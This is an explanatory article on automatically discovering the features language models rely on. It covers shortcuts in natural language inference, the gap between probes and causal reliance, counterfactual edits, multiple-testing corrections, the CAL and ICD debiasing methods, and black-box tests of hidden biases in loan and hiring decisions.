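# Automatically discovering human-interpretable features that language models rely on

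## What it means for a language model to rely on a feature

A language model is a neural network that learns from text to continue, classify or judge other text. It can give right answers by relying on features of its input that nobody intended it to use. For example, it may choose between two answers based on which comes first, or judge a job application based on the gender that a name suggests. Researchers now have methods that automatically search for such features and describe them in words or rules a person can read. Natural language inference is a good place to start because people had already found many such features in that task by hand.

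In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). Much of the training data comes from crowd workers. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) presented MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 labelled pairs. To build it, 387 workers read premises from ten genres of English and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect.

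The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could label this pair correctly by working out who paid whom, or by applying a much simpler rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. Both methods give the same answer here, so a good score on pairs like this doesn't show which one the model uses. They give different answers when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", because the hypothesis still contains only words from the premise but no longer follows from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used 30 templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 such pairs. They designed it so that word-matching rules of this kind fail on half of the pairs.

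BERT, Google's 2018 model, scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right on pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, but it scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, where guessing would give 50%. The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a second rule about negation and keep the overlap rule. When the team added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, most of the models they tested did very well on HANS.

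A *feature* is a property of the input that one can describe to a person, such as word overlap or the presence of a list in an answer. Word overlap is also a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it.

### Correlated, readable, used

A feature can correlate with the label in a dataset, be readable from the model's internal state, or affect the model's answer. These are separate facts, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, they may conclude that a model uses a shortcut because the shortcut exists in the data.

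Counting can show that a feature correlates with a label, but not that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, mined ten features from MNLI that predict a label, then tested which of them two models use. One feature was that the premise contains "always" or "every" while the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". The odds of contradiction are ten times higher when this feature is present, but neither BERT nor its more heavily trained successor RoBERTa used it. BERT used the other nine features, and RoBERTa used six of them. On film reviews, BERT used none of the 13 word features that could be tested, although these were strongly correlated with the label. This last result is hard to interpret because the edits used in the test had to preserve the review's sentiment. They may often have replaced one positive word with another, which would hardly change the output of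 a model that relies on sentiment words.

Readability concerns the *hidden state*, the vector of numbers with which a model represents a text at one of its layers. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, use the vector of the last token (a word or piece of a word) at the top layer. To test whether a hidden state carries a property, researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the vector. A probe can succeed even when the property doesn't help with the model's task, so its success is weaker evidence of reliance than it may seem. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models only on MNLI sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still predicted tense from the models' sentence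 vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well as on models trained on ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to between 60 and 63% when the models started from random ones.

BERT's failure on HANS is probably a case of the same kind. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. BERT most likely encoded this distinction but did not use it to answer the HANS examples.

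The gap also appears in newer and larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads true or false from the hidden state of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They broke that state into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Removing parts that matter to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many parts they removed. Removing the same number of parts that matter only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random parts flipped 1%.

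### Reliance and counterfactual edits

A language model *relies on* a feature if changing the feature, with all else held fixed, changes the model's output. To test whether a model relies on word overlap, for example, one would change only the overlap and check whether the answer changes.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the same idea formally, from the opposite side. Let Z be the feature, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z and nothing else had differed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

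f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

leaving aside cases of probability zero. Reliance is the failure of this equation. The definition is silent on whether the reliance is a fault, which Veitch and colleagues leave to the analyst's judgement of the particular use.

Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′). Veitch and colleagues show that invariance leaves statistical traces in ordinary data, but a model can show these traces without being invariant, so someone has to write the missing text. A *counterfactual edit* is a rewritten input that changes one feature and should leave the rest as it was. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid people to write such edits for 2,299 restaurant reviews. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", which changes only the opinion of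 the food. The feature's effect on a model for that review is the model's output on the edited text minus its output on the original. Abraham and colleagues found that most existing explanation methods, which don't use the human edits, could not predict these differences better than a simple baseline.

Averaging the differences over many inputs measures *bias*, a systematic shift in a model's output caused by a feature, which is slightly different from reliance. Suppose that adding a sentence to 1,000 loan applications turns 40 refusals into approvals and 40 approvals into refusals. If that is more flips than random variation in the model's answers would produce, the model relies on the sentence, even though its approval rate hasn't changed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) uses "bias" in this descriptive sense, which doesn't imply that the shift is wrong. Its test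 checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other, so it would not detect the model's reliance on the sentence in this example.

Edits also have a weakness, because changing one property of a text usually changes others. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about a woman selling bamboo sticks, with the contradicting hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". To test whether a model reacts to the word "not", one might rewrite this as "A woman is giving all of her sticks away for free". The rewrite removes the negation while keeping the contradiction and the number of words, but it also adds "giving" and "free", which could themselves change the output. Ravuru and Srivastava, who used GPT-4o to make their edits, audited 100 that had passed their automatic checks and found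 that 94 kept the right label. They also concede that an edit cannot hold every other property fixed, and that when several features occur together their method removes them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

HANS alone does not quite prove that BERT relies on overlap. It keeps the overlap complete while varying the correct label, and BERT's answers fail to follow the label. Something else that the template sentences share could in principle be pushing the model towards "entailment". Ravuru and Srivastava ran the complementary test, editing examples to remove the overlap while keeping the label the same. All three of their overlap features passed that test on both BERT and RoBERTa.

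### Testing many candidates at once

An automatic search tests dozens or thousands of features, so a significant result is weaker evidence than it would be if only one feature were tested. Suppose a researcher tests 100 features that have no effect and accepts each one whose result would come up by chance less than 5% of the time. About five will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%.

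The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each must pass at 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false find below 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues do this. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) especially needed the correction because it tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, an older inference dataset built on image captions, for a link with a label. An uncorrected threshold of 1% could have produced about 280 false finds. Ravuru and Srivastava use a milder rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false finds among all finds, and they retest the remaining candidates on held-out data. Under both methods, each candidate needs stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows, so the search misses weak but real features.

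### Shortcuts found by hand, 2018 to 2022

People found the early shortcuts by looking at data and following up suspicions. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI right, while always giving the most common label gets around 35%. The clues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a contradiction quickly, they put in "nobody" or "never". For an entailment they replaced a dog with an animal, and for a neutral sentence they added a purpose. They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, since the sample answers for SNLI contained the words "animals" and "outdoors" and the phrase "to catch a stick".

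Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the leading models of the day relied heavily on these clues, because the models did much worse on the examples that the premise-blind classifier got wrong. This evidence is suggestive, but those examples may simply be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested reliance more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They edited the context so that the right label changed while the clue stayed in place, and found that RoBERTa mostly followed the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

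*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped cases from vision, language and medicine under the name "shortcut learning". In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new pictures of the same kind, but it can only guess when the shapes appear in other places, because it learned their location. It had no way to learn from the training pictures that people meant it to use shape. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed that experts write small variations around each test example, and that a model get credit only if it is right on all of them.

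The analysis in *Competency Problems* suggests that no amount of this work would produce a complete list of shortcuts. Suppose that a word is unrelated to a two-way label in unbiased language, and that data collectors discard a fraction r of the examples in which the word occurs with one of the labels. The remaining examples with the word then have the other label with probability 1/(2 − r) instead of 1/2. For r = 0.1 this is 52.6%. That deviation is about half a standard error in 100 occurrences of the word, too small to notice, but more than five standard errors in 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore exposes more shortcuts, and also gives a model more evidence to learn them from. The words that stood out in SNLI included "for", "to", "there" and "near", which hardly anyone would have suspected. Gardner and colleagues also found that a small model trained on SNLI gave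 a label up to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, for the words most strongly associated with it than for those least associated with it, although they had to use unnatural one-word inputs. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that premise-blind classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models instead of people.

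### Four ways to automate the search

Sun and colleagues call it impractical to identify biases by hand, one at a time. Their method uses the hidden states of the *target model*, the model under study, to find pairs of inputs that the model represents almost identically but that have different correct answers. GPT-4 then describes what the pairs share. Arcuschin and colleagues, like Ravuru and Srivastava, have a language model propose features, which they test on the target model with edited inputs. Other researchers decompose the model's activations, or the texts themselves, into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and search among those. In the most theoretical approach, researchers assume that a few hidden causes produce the behaviour and work out when the data determine them uniquely.

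These approaches differ in how much the search for features still depends on *human priors*, the knowledge or assumptions that people supply in advance. They also differ on the evidence needed to show that the model uses the features found.

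## Finding biases in hidden states with causal-guided active learning

In August 2024, Sun and colleagues presented causal-guided active learning (CAL), which searches a model's hidden states for biases without needing a list of suspected features. The idea is that if a model represents two inputs similarly even though their correct answers differ, whatever the two representations share is probably a bias.

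### The argument from causal invariance

Sun and colleagues divide an input text X into its meaning S and its biased patterns B, such as the order of the options, a negation or a word that indicates gender. The meaning determines the right answer Y in every dataset, so they call this relation causal and invariant. The relation between B and Y is only a correlation, which can change from one dataset to the next. For example, the better of two responses may usually come first in one dataset and second in another. *C2PO* (2025) later expressed the same ideal as a condition of independence, under which the response should not depend on any spurious feature, given the valid meaning of the input.

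Suppose two inputs, i and j, have nearly the same hidden states, hᵢ and hⱼ. If hidden states recorded only the meaning that matters to the task, the inputs would have nearly the same meaning and therefore the same right answer. If their right answers differ, the hidden states must be missing whatever separates the two cases, and must be similar because of something other than the relevant meaning. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two inputs share a bias, Bᵢ = Bⱼ.

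The argument is stronger for a language model because it computes its next-token probabilities from the same top-layer vector that CAL compares. Two inputs with the same vector must get the same answer, so if their right answers differ, the model is wrong about at least one of them. Such a pair identifies two cases that this particular model fails to separate but should. Counting correlations in the training data can't identify such failures. The search also doesn't require anyone to first suspect a cause, such as word overlap, or write an edit that removes it.

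### From pairs of inputs to a named feature

CAL first collects *counter example pairs*. Two inputs form such a pair if

cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) > τ and Yᵢ ≠ Yⱼ,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the hidden states, τ is a threshold, and Yᵢ and Yⱼ are the right answers recorded in the dataset, usually called gold answers. Three further criteria narrow the collection:

- The *predictive criterion* requires the model to answer at least one of the two inputs correctly. If it fails on both, they may simply be too hard or too ambiguous for it.
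- The *influential criterion* requires the model to answer one of them wrongly and to give its right answer a probability below a second threshold. A low probability suggests that the bias had a strong effect.
- The *typical criterion* requires the model to give both inputs the same answer, because it is easier to summarise a bias that always pushes in one direction.

When the task has a fixed set of answers, two inputs meet the criteria if the model represents them similarly and gives both the same answer, which is right for one and clearly wrong for the other.

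Position bias is the clearest example. Suppose the target model is acting as an *LLM judge*, a language model used to decide which of two responses is better. In the first input, the better response comes first, and the model correctly answers A. The second input contains the same responses in the opposite order, so the right answer is B, but the model answers A again. If the hidden states for the two inputs are similar enough and the model gave B a low enough probability the second time, the pair meets every criterion. A preference for the first position can explain both choices. If the model had instead preferred the wording or length of one response, it would have answered B after the swap.

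CAL then extracts what the two hidden states share, one element at a time. For the k-th element it computes

|hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ| / |hᵢₖ + hⱼₖ|.

If the result is below a threshold μ, CAL keeps the average of the two elements, and otherwise it writes 0. With μ = 0.05, for example, elements of 0.50 and 0.46 give a result of about 0.042, so CAL keeps their average, 0.48. Elements of 0.50 and 0.10 give about 0.67, so CAL writes 0. Sun and colleagues set μ so that about 15% of the elements counted as similar for Llama-2 on MNLI. They wanted a strict threshold so that the resulting vector would contain little besides the bias.

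Next, principal component analysis reduces each of these vectors to two numbers, its coordinates along the two directions in which the vectors vary most. These two directions account for over 96% of the variance. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups densely packed points and marks isolated points as outliers. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance.

Clusters don't come with descriptions. Ravuru and Srivastava criticize an earlier method for clustering a classifier's representations and returning only numbered groups. CAL uses GPT-4 to describe each cluster. GPT-4 receives up to 500 pairs from the cluster, five at a time, with the gold answers and the model's answers. For each batch, it looks for a property that the inputs share and completes the sentence "X is not related to Y", where Y is the goal of the task. It then condenses these sentences into the three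 most common properties.

The first prompt states as a fact that the model captures the same type of bias in all the pairs and mainly bases its predictions on it, so GPT-4 has little reason to answer that the pairs have nothing in common. The prompt allows GPT-4 to answer "no" only in the second round, if every candidate has come up just once.

In active learning, an algorithm usually selects the examples whose labels would be most useful and sends them to a person to label. CAL also selects examples, but they already have labels, and it chooses those on which a bias seems to have the most influence. A language model replaces the human labeller and describes the bias instead of providing a label.

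The method produced plausible features from the hidden states of Llama-2-13B on three datasets. For Chatbot, in which a judge compares two responses, GPT-4 named position, verbosity and format, all of which other researchers had already reported separately. It also named "the presence of specific details or a confident tone", which Sun and colleagues describe as previously unreported. For MNLI, it named word overlap, similarity of meaning, and speculative words in the hypothesis, such as "perhaps" and "possibly". For BBQ, a set of questions written to expose stereotypes, it recovered seven of the nine types of stereotype built into the dataset.

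### Other reasons for similar hidden states

The argument infers that inputs share a bias because their hidden states leave out a relevant difference, but this can happen without a shared bias. A model may fail to distinguish two cases because its representation is too coarse to record a small but decisive detail, or because the right answer is debatable.

Sun and colleagues show two pairs of inputs that DBSCAN marked as outliers, and both look like cases of this kind. In one, the wrongly answered input has the premise "today, nothing remains except the foundations" and the hypothesis "the rest was destroyed centuries ago". The gold answer is neutral because the premise gives no date, but Llama-2 answered entailment. This input is paired with unrelated sentences about a man who will be ready for the next modernist revolution, which Llama-2 answered correctly. The two inputs share no obvious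 surface feature. Llama-2 may simply have failed to account for when the destruction happened. The criteria alone don't exclude such pairs, so CAL depends on the clustering to remove them.

Some of the pairs inside the clusters are also less clear than the position example. To illustrate a bias towards long responses, Sun and colleagues pair a question about where the band Nirvana formed with one about the phrase "a thousand hundreds". Llama-2 preferred the longer response both times, and it was wrong the second time. But the longer response was also response B both times, so a preference for the second position would explain this pair equally well. A larger set of pairs could separate the two explanations, but only if the longer response is sometimes response A.

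The BBQ example has a more serious problem. GPT-4's description for it is "occupational status". In the wrongly answered input, one man is a pharmacist and the other a farm worker, and Llama-2 assumed without evidence that the pharmacist could buy a home without government help. In the correctly answered input, the text says which family uses housing vouchers and both men are farm workers, so occupation can't have decided the answer. The two inputs share a topic, two surnames and the answer letter B, any of which could have made the hidden states similar.

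The answer letter may be the most important of these. Since the model produces its answer from the vector that CAL compares, that vector probably encodes the answer strongly. Any two inputs that get the same answer would then have fairly similar vectors, whatever else they share, and the similarity threshold would often do little more than match a wrong "entailment" with many correct ones. The number of pairs is consistent with this. In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues kept between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs, but these contained only 30 to 70 different wrongly answered inputs. Each error therefore appeared in at least 140 pairs on average, so a dense cluster of thousands of pairs may come from only a few errors.

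To help settle this, one could give GPT-4, as a control, random pairs of examples where the model gave the same answer, correctly in one case and wrongly in the other, without requiring similar hidden states. If GPT-4 named the same features, the hidden states would have contributed little. Sun and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A shared part can also contain meaning that the model ought to use. *Towards Stable Natural Language Understanding via Information Entropy Guided Debiasing* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2023), by several members of the same group, found that earlier automatic methods can miss some biases and mistake the meaning of the input for a bias. CAL's element-by-element comparison has no step that separates bias from meaning. It relies on the theory that the shared part of a counter example pair must be bias.

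### What happens when the model is warned

Sun and colleagues tested their results by trying to suppress the biases through the prompt, without retraining the model. The zero-shot version adds a sentence saying that the named features are unrelated to the task's goal. The few-shot version shows the model some inputs it had answered wrongly, with the correct answers, and tells it not to use biased information.

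They compared both with ordinary prompts and with methods based on already known biases. For Chatbot and the similar dataset MT-Bench, the known-bias method swaps the positions of the two responses. For the other datasets, it uses a hand-written warning. UNQOVER, like BBQ, tests for stereotypes. The table gives percentage agreement with the majority of human judges for Chatbot and MT-Bench, and percentage accuracy for the rest.

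| Model and method | Chatbot | MT-Bench | MNLI | HANS | BBQ | UNQOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot | 38.9 | 34.5 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, known biases | 42.7 | 41.2 | 67.2 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot CAL | 40.5 | 43.3 | 67.4 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, few-shot | 40.4 | 46.9 | 66.1 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, few-shot CAL | 41.6 | 49.8 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 32.3 |
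| Vicuna-13B, zero-shot | 35.2 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 47.9 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna-13B, known biases | 38.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna-13B, zero-shot CAL | 39.9 | 50.0 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| Vicuna-13B, few-shot | 37.3 | 46.9 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 48.9 |
| Vicuna-13B, few-shot CAL | 39.8 | 49.4 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 58.5 |

Zero-shot CAL beat the ordinary zero-shot prompt in all twelve comparisons. It beat the known-bias methods in nine, but by less than a point in six of those. Swapping positions worked better for Llama-2 on Chatbot, and the hand-written warning worked better for Vicuna on BBQ. Overall, CAL seems to have roughly matched what people had worked out by hand, which makes it useful for a task that nobody has studied.

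The most informative result is on HANS, the test set where the word-overlap rule fails half the time. With the zero-shot warning, Llama-2's accuracy rose only from 52.9% to 55.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Nearly all of that gain came from the part of HANS that tests word overlap in general, where accuracy rose from 56.8% to 65.9%. On the other two parts, it went from 52.0% to 52.6% where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 50.0% to 48.1% where it is a complete grammatical unit within the premise. Word overlap is one of the features that GPT-4 had named on MNLI, and if the warning had made the model more careful in general, or made it try harder, the gains would probably have been more even across the three parts.

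The few-shot version reached 59.3% on HANS, against 53.1% with ordinary examples. This gain is better evidence for the selection of inputs than for GPT-4's descriptions, because the few-shot prompt doesn't contain the descriptions. On MNLI itself, however, few-shot CAL did worse than ordinary examples with both models, by 2.0 and 1.5 points.

Much of Llama-2's improvement on UNQOVER, from 23.4% to 60.3%, came from human wording. With CAL's own sentence pattern, the score was only 26.3%. The rest of the gain came when Sun and colleagues put the features CAL had found into the known-bias method's hand-written template, which tells the model to choose the "unknown" option when it lacks information.

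Sun and colleagues also used only two of the named features in their main results, both from the largest cluster, because prompts that listed more could lower accuracy even when each feature helped on its own. Using the open model Qwen1.5-72B instead of GPT-4 to write the descriptions made little difference, except on UNQOVER, where the score fell from 60.3% to 51.0%.

They also gave GPT-4 the warnings derived from Llama-2. GPT-4 improved on five datasets, including HANS (from 65.1% to 67.8%) and UNQOVER (from 88.9% to 98.7%), but fell from 90.7% to 87.0% on BBQ. With 3,000 BBQ questions, a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the warnings made a model that already avoided most stereotypes too ready to answer "unknown", even when the text gave the answer, as it does for many BBQ questions. A warning based on a feature found in one model therefore may not help another. Better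 accuracy after a warning also may not prove that a model relied on the feature, since a warning can change much more than the use of one feature.

### Later tests on newer models

Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023 and are long obsolete. Sun, Kan and colleagues tested CAL on three newer open models in *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (May 2025). They also checked which known biases remained in ChatGPT-4o. For each feature, they selected inputs that had it, with equal numbers of each gold answer, and counted the model's answers. For instance, when the hypothesis was more than five words shorter than the premise, ChatGPT-4o answered entailment 43.7% of the time, although entailment was correct for only 33.3% of the inputs. ChatGPT-4o also answered entailment too often on inputs with speculative words, a feature that CAL had found on MNLI. This supports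 CAL's finding on a different and stronger model, although inputs with speculative words may differ from others in further ways.

The team used these features to build a benchmark of 12,000 template sentences, each with five features that all push towards entailment. In one example, a judge called Emerson considers the details of an art exhibit, and the hypothesis is "He could consider the intricate details of the art exhibit." The gold answer is neutral because the premise doesn't give Emerson's gender. Zero-shot CAL raised accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 40.8% to 47.8% for Gemma-3-27B and from 34.2% to 36.6% for Qwen3-8B. Guessing gives 33.3%, since the three answers are equally common.

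The same models scored 75 to 81% on HANS when given no warning, and CAL changed their scores by between −0.4 and +3.0 points, so it had much less to correct there than with Llama-2.

Results from batch calibration, a rival method in the same tests, cast doubt on how much the search for features adds. Batch calibration measures how far a model leans towards each answer across a batch of inputs, then subtracts that leaning, without identifying any features. On the five-feature benchmark it beat CAL in four of six comparisons, including all three with few-shot prompts. The benchmark suits batch calibration because every feature pushes the model towards the same answer. Still, someone who only wants higher accuracy on such data can get it without knowing what misled the model, so the case for CAL has to rest on its descriptions of the features.

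### Removing a feature's information from the training data

The group's next method changes the training data instead of the prompt. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) introduces ICD, which rewrites training examples until a feature found by an automatic search carries no information about the answer.

Let Y be the answer and B the feature, with B = 1 if the feature is present and B = 0 if it is absent. The entropy of the answer,

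H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

measures in bits how uncertain the answer is before one looks at the feature. The information gain is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces that uncertainty:

IG(Y; B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B).

Writing out both entropies and collecting terms gives

IG(Y; B) = Σ_b P(b) Σ_y P(y | b) log₂ [P(y | b) / P(y)].

The inner sum is never negative, and it is zero only if P(y | b) = P(y) for every answer y. The information gain is therefore zero exactly when the answers have the same distribution with and without the feature. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to the balance condition P(b | y) = P(b), which requires the feature to be equally common among the examples of each answer. If each answer has the same number of examples, the feature must occur in the same number of examples for each answer.

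For example, a sentiment task might have 200 sentences, 100 negative and 100 positive, with the word "not" in 80 of the negative sentences and 20 of the positive ones. Before checking for the word, the uncertainty about a sentence's label is 1 bit. Of the 100 sentences with "not", 80% are negative, and of the 100 without it, 80% are positive, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.722 bits in both groups. The information gain is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

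To balance the data, one can rewrite 60 of the 80 positive sentences that lack "not" so that they contain it and stay positive. For example, "The food was good" might become "The food was not bad at all". The word then occurs in 80 positive and 80 negative sentences, so half of the sentences with it and half of those without it are negative, and the information gain is zero. Rewriting only 30 sentences would remove roughly three quarters of the information gain, leaving about 0.073 bits.

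Training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the rewritten data improved their results on HANS, SNLI and PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. Their results on MNLI fell slightly. This is what one would expect if the models had stopped using a shortcut that works on MNLI's own test data but fails on HANS.

The balance condition is exact, but it covers only the measured feature. In the example, "not" alone no longer predicts the answer, but "not bad" now predicts a positive one, and a model could learn that instead. The rewriting model may also introduce other differences between the classes, such as longer sentences in only one of them. ICD balances only the first feature on its list for each task, so any others stay as they were.

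Zero information gain is also a property of the data, so the feature may never have mattered to the model. On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found no word feature that BERT demonstrably used, and debiasing on the features they had found in the data did not help. The word "not" is also difficult to handle because it often does change the sentiment of a sentence. Balancing its frequency stops a model from relying on how often the word appears, but the model still needs to use the word in context to classify the sentence correctly.

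Both methods need information that researchers can't always obtain. CAL needs the target model's hidden states and the probability it gives the gold answer, which companies usually don't release for proprietary models. For this reason, Sun, Kan and colleagues could not run it on ChatGPT-4o, and the experiment with GPT-4 only used features taken from Llama-2. CAL also needs gold answers that a program can compare with the model's output. Sun and colleagues used exact string matching, which works for "entailment" or "B" but not for a free reply to a user, where two good answers may share hardly any words. The ICD experiments therefore left out Lima, a dataset of open-ended dialogue.

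## Proposing features in words and testing them with edited inputs

A bank that screens loan applications with a proprietary model can't use CAL, because it can't access the model's hidden states and has no correct answers for the applicants it rejected. It can still make a counterfactual edit to an application and see whether the decision changes.

In February 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues turned this test into an automatic search. One language model, the *proposer*, suggests candidate features in words, and another writes pairs of inputs that differ in one of these features. The researchers treat the target model as a black box, sending it text and reading its replies without examining its internal workings.

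### The case for a black box

The main advantage of this approach is that it measures reliance directly, by testing whether a paired edit changes the model's decision. With CAL, researchers have to infer a bias from similar vectors.

The black-box search also benefits from describing a feature before testing it. It starts with a phrase, such as "formal tone", and uses the edits to test whether the model relies on that feature. CAL instead finds a cluster first and then has GPT-4 describe it, so the description may not fit. The proposer in the black-box search doesn't need any insight into the target model, because the test will usually reject a feature that the model ignores, and a wrong guess wastes only some computing. The main weakness of the approach is that it can't discover a feature that the proposer never names.

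The search is also fairly cheap. For three tasks and seven target models, Arcuschin and colleagues sent 3.9 million requests and paid about $5,000, or $97 for each bias they found. Four of the seven models were proprietary, and outsiders can use them only by sending them text.

### From 30 inputs to a tested feature

The target model decided whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student, and in each task it reasoned in writing before answering yes or no. The data were 1,336 résumés paired with job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

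An embedding model turns each input into a vector, and a clustering algorithm uses the vectors to sort the inputs into ten groups of similar inputs. The proposer, OpenAI's o3, receives three inputs from each group, so the 30 inputs are likely to cover the main kinds of applicant.

The o3 model guesses which features a biased or dishonest person might use without admitting it, and its prompt directs it towards protected attributes and incidental details. o3 never sees the target model's responses, so it can't base its guesses on chance patterns in them. The later tests use between 766 and 2,500 inputs per feature, so the 30 inputs used to generate the guesses have little influence on the results.

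For each feature, o3 writes one instruction for adding it, another for removing it, and a short guide to recognising it in the model's reasoning. For loans, it produced 256 candidates, and 152 remained after the researchers merged duplicates and removed features whose edits changed too many other things. For hiring, 90 of 260 remained, and for admissions, 79 of 131.

GPT-4.1-mini then follows the instructions to write two versions of every input, a positive one that has the feature and a negative one that lacks it or has its opposite. To test gender in hiring, for example, it might put "Allen Kelly (He/him)" at the top of one version and "Allison Kelly (She/her)" at the top of the other, and keep the rest of the résumé the same.

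Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unverbalized biases, their term for features that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasoning. GPT-5-mini therefore checks whether the target model's responses cite each feature as a reason, first on unedited inputs before the tests, and then during the tests on pairs in which the decision flipped. At either point, the pipeline drops any feature cited in more than 30% of the responses. GPT-5-mini agreed with the consensus of two human readers on 84 of 100 responses. When it erred, it tended to mark a feature as cited when the readers had not.

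These checks remove some of the clearest cases of reliance. Placing a job candidate in the employer's city instead of a distant country raised the interview rate by 20 percentage points. Statements about taking online courses, compared with no sign of a wish to learn, raised it by 18 points. The pipeline discarded both features because they appeared openly in the model's reasoning, and no effect in the final results exceeds 6 points. On the admissions task, the check on unedited inputs removed 78 to 87% of the candidate features, depending on the model, before the pipeline tested any edits. A full list of the features that a model relies on would require running the edits without these checks.

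### The mathematics of flipped decisions

For a given feature, let b be the number of inputs that the model accepts only in the positive version, and c the number that it accepts only in the negative version. With n pairs in total, the effect size is

Δ = (b − c) / n.

This equals the difference between the two acceptance rates, since pairs with the same decision cancel out.

Some decisions flip at random. The target models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes their answers partly random, and gave one answer to each version. Even two identical applications would therefore sometimes get different decisions. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, allows for this. If the feature pushes the model neither way, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. Among b + c flips, b then has mean (b + c)/2 and standard deviation √(b + c)/2. The distance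 of b from its mean, measured in standard deviations, is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Suppose each loan application has two versions, one giving the applicant a minority religion and the other a majority religion. In an illustrative set of 2,500 pairs, 224 decisions flip in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it. The effect is (224 − 131)/2,500 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points, which matches the effect Arcuschin and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4. With 355 flips in total, z = 93/√355 ≈ 4.9, an imbalance that chance alone would produce less than once in a million tests. If the same difference came from 1,000 flips, z would be only 2.9, because a more erratic model produces larger imbalances by chance.

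On loans, 84 candidates were tested on Claude Sonnet 4, so the Bonferroni correction required each to reach p < 0.05/84 ≈ 0.0006, which corresponds to a z of about 3.43. In a separate run with 281 candidates, Gemma-2-9B approved 2.2 percentage points more loans when the applicant was female, an effect as large as some that count as findings for other models. Its p-value of 0.003 would easily have passed if this had been the only test, but the corrected threshold was 0.05/281 ≈ 0.0002.

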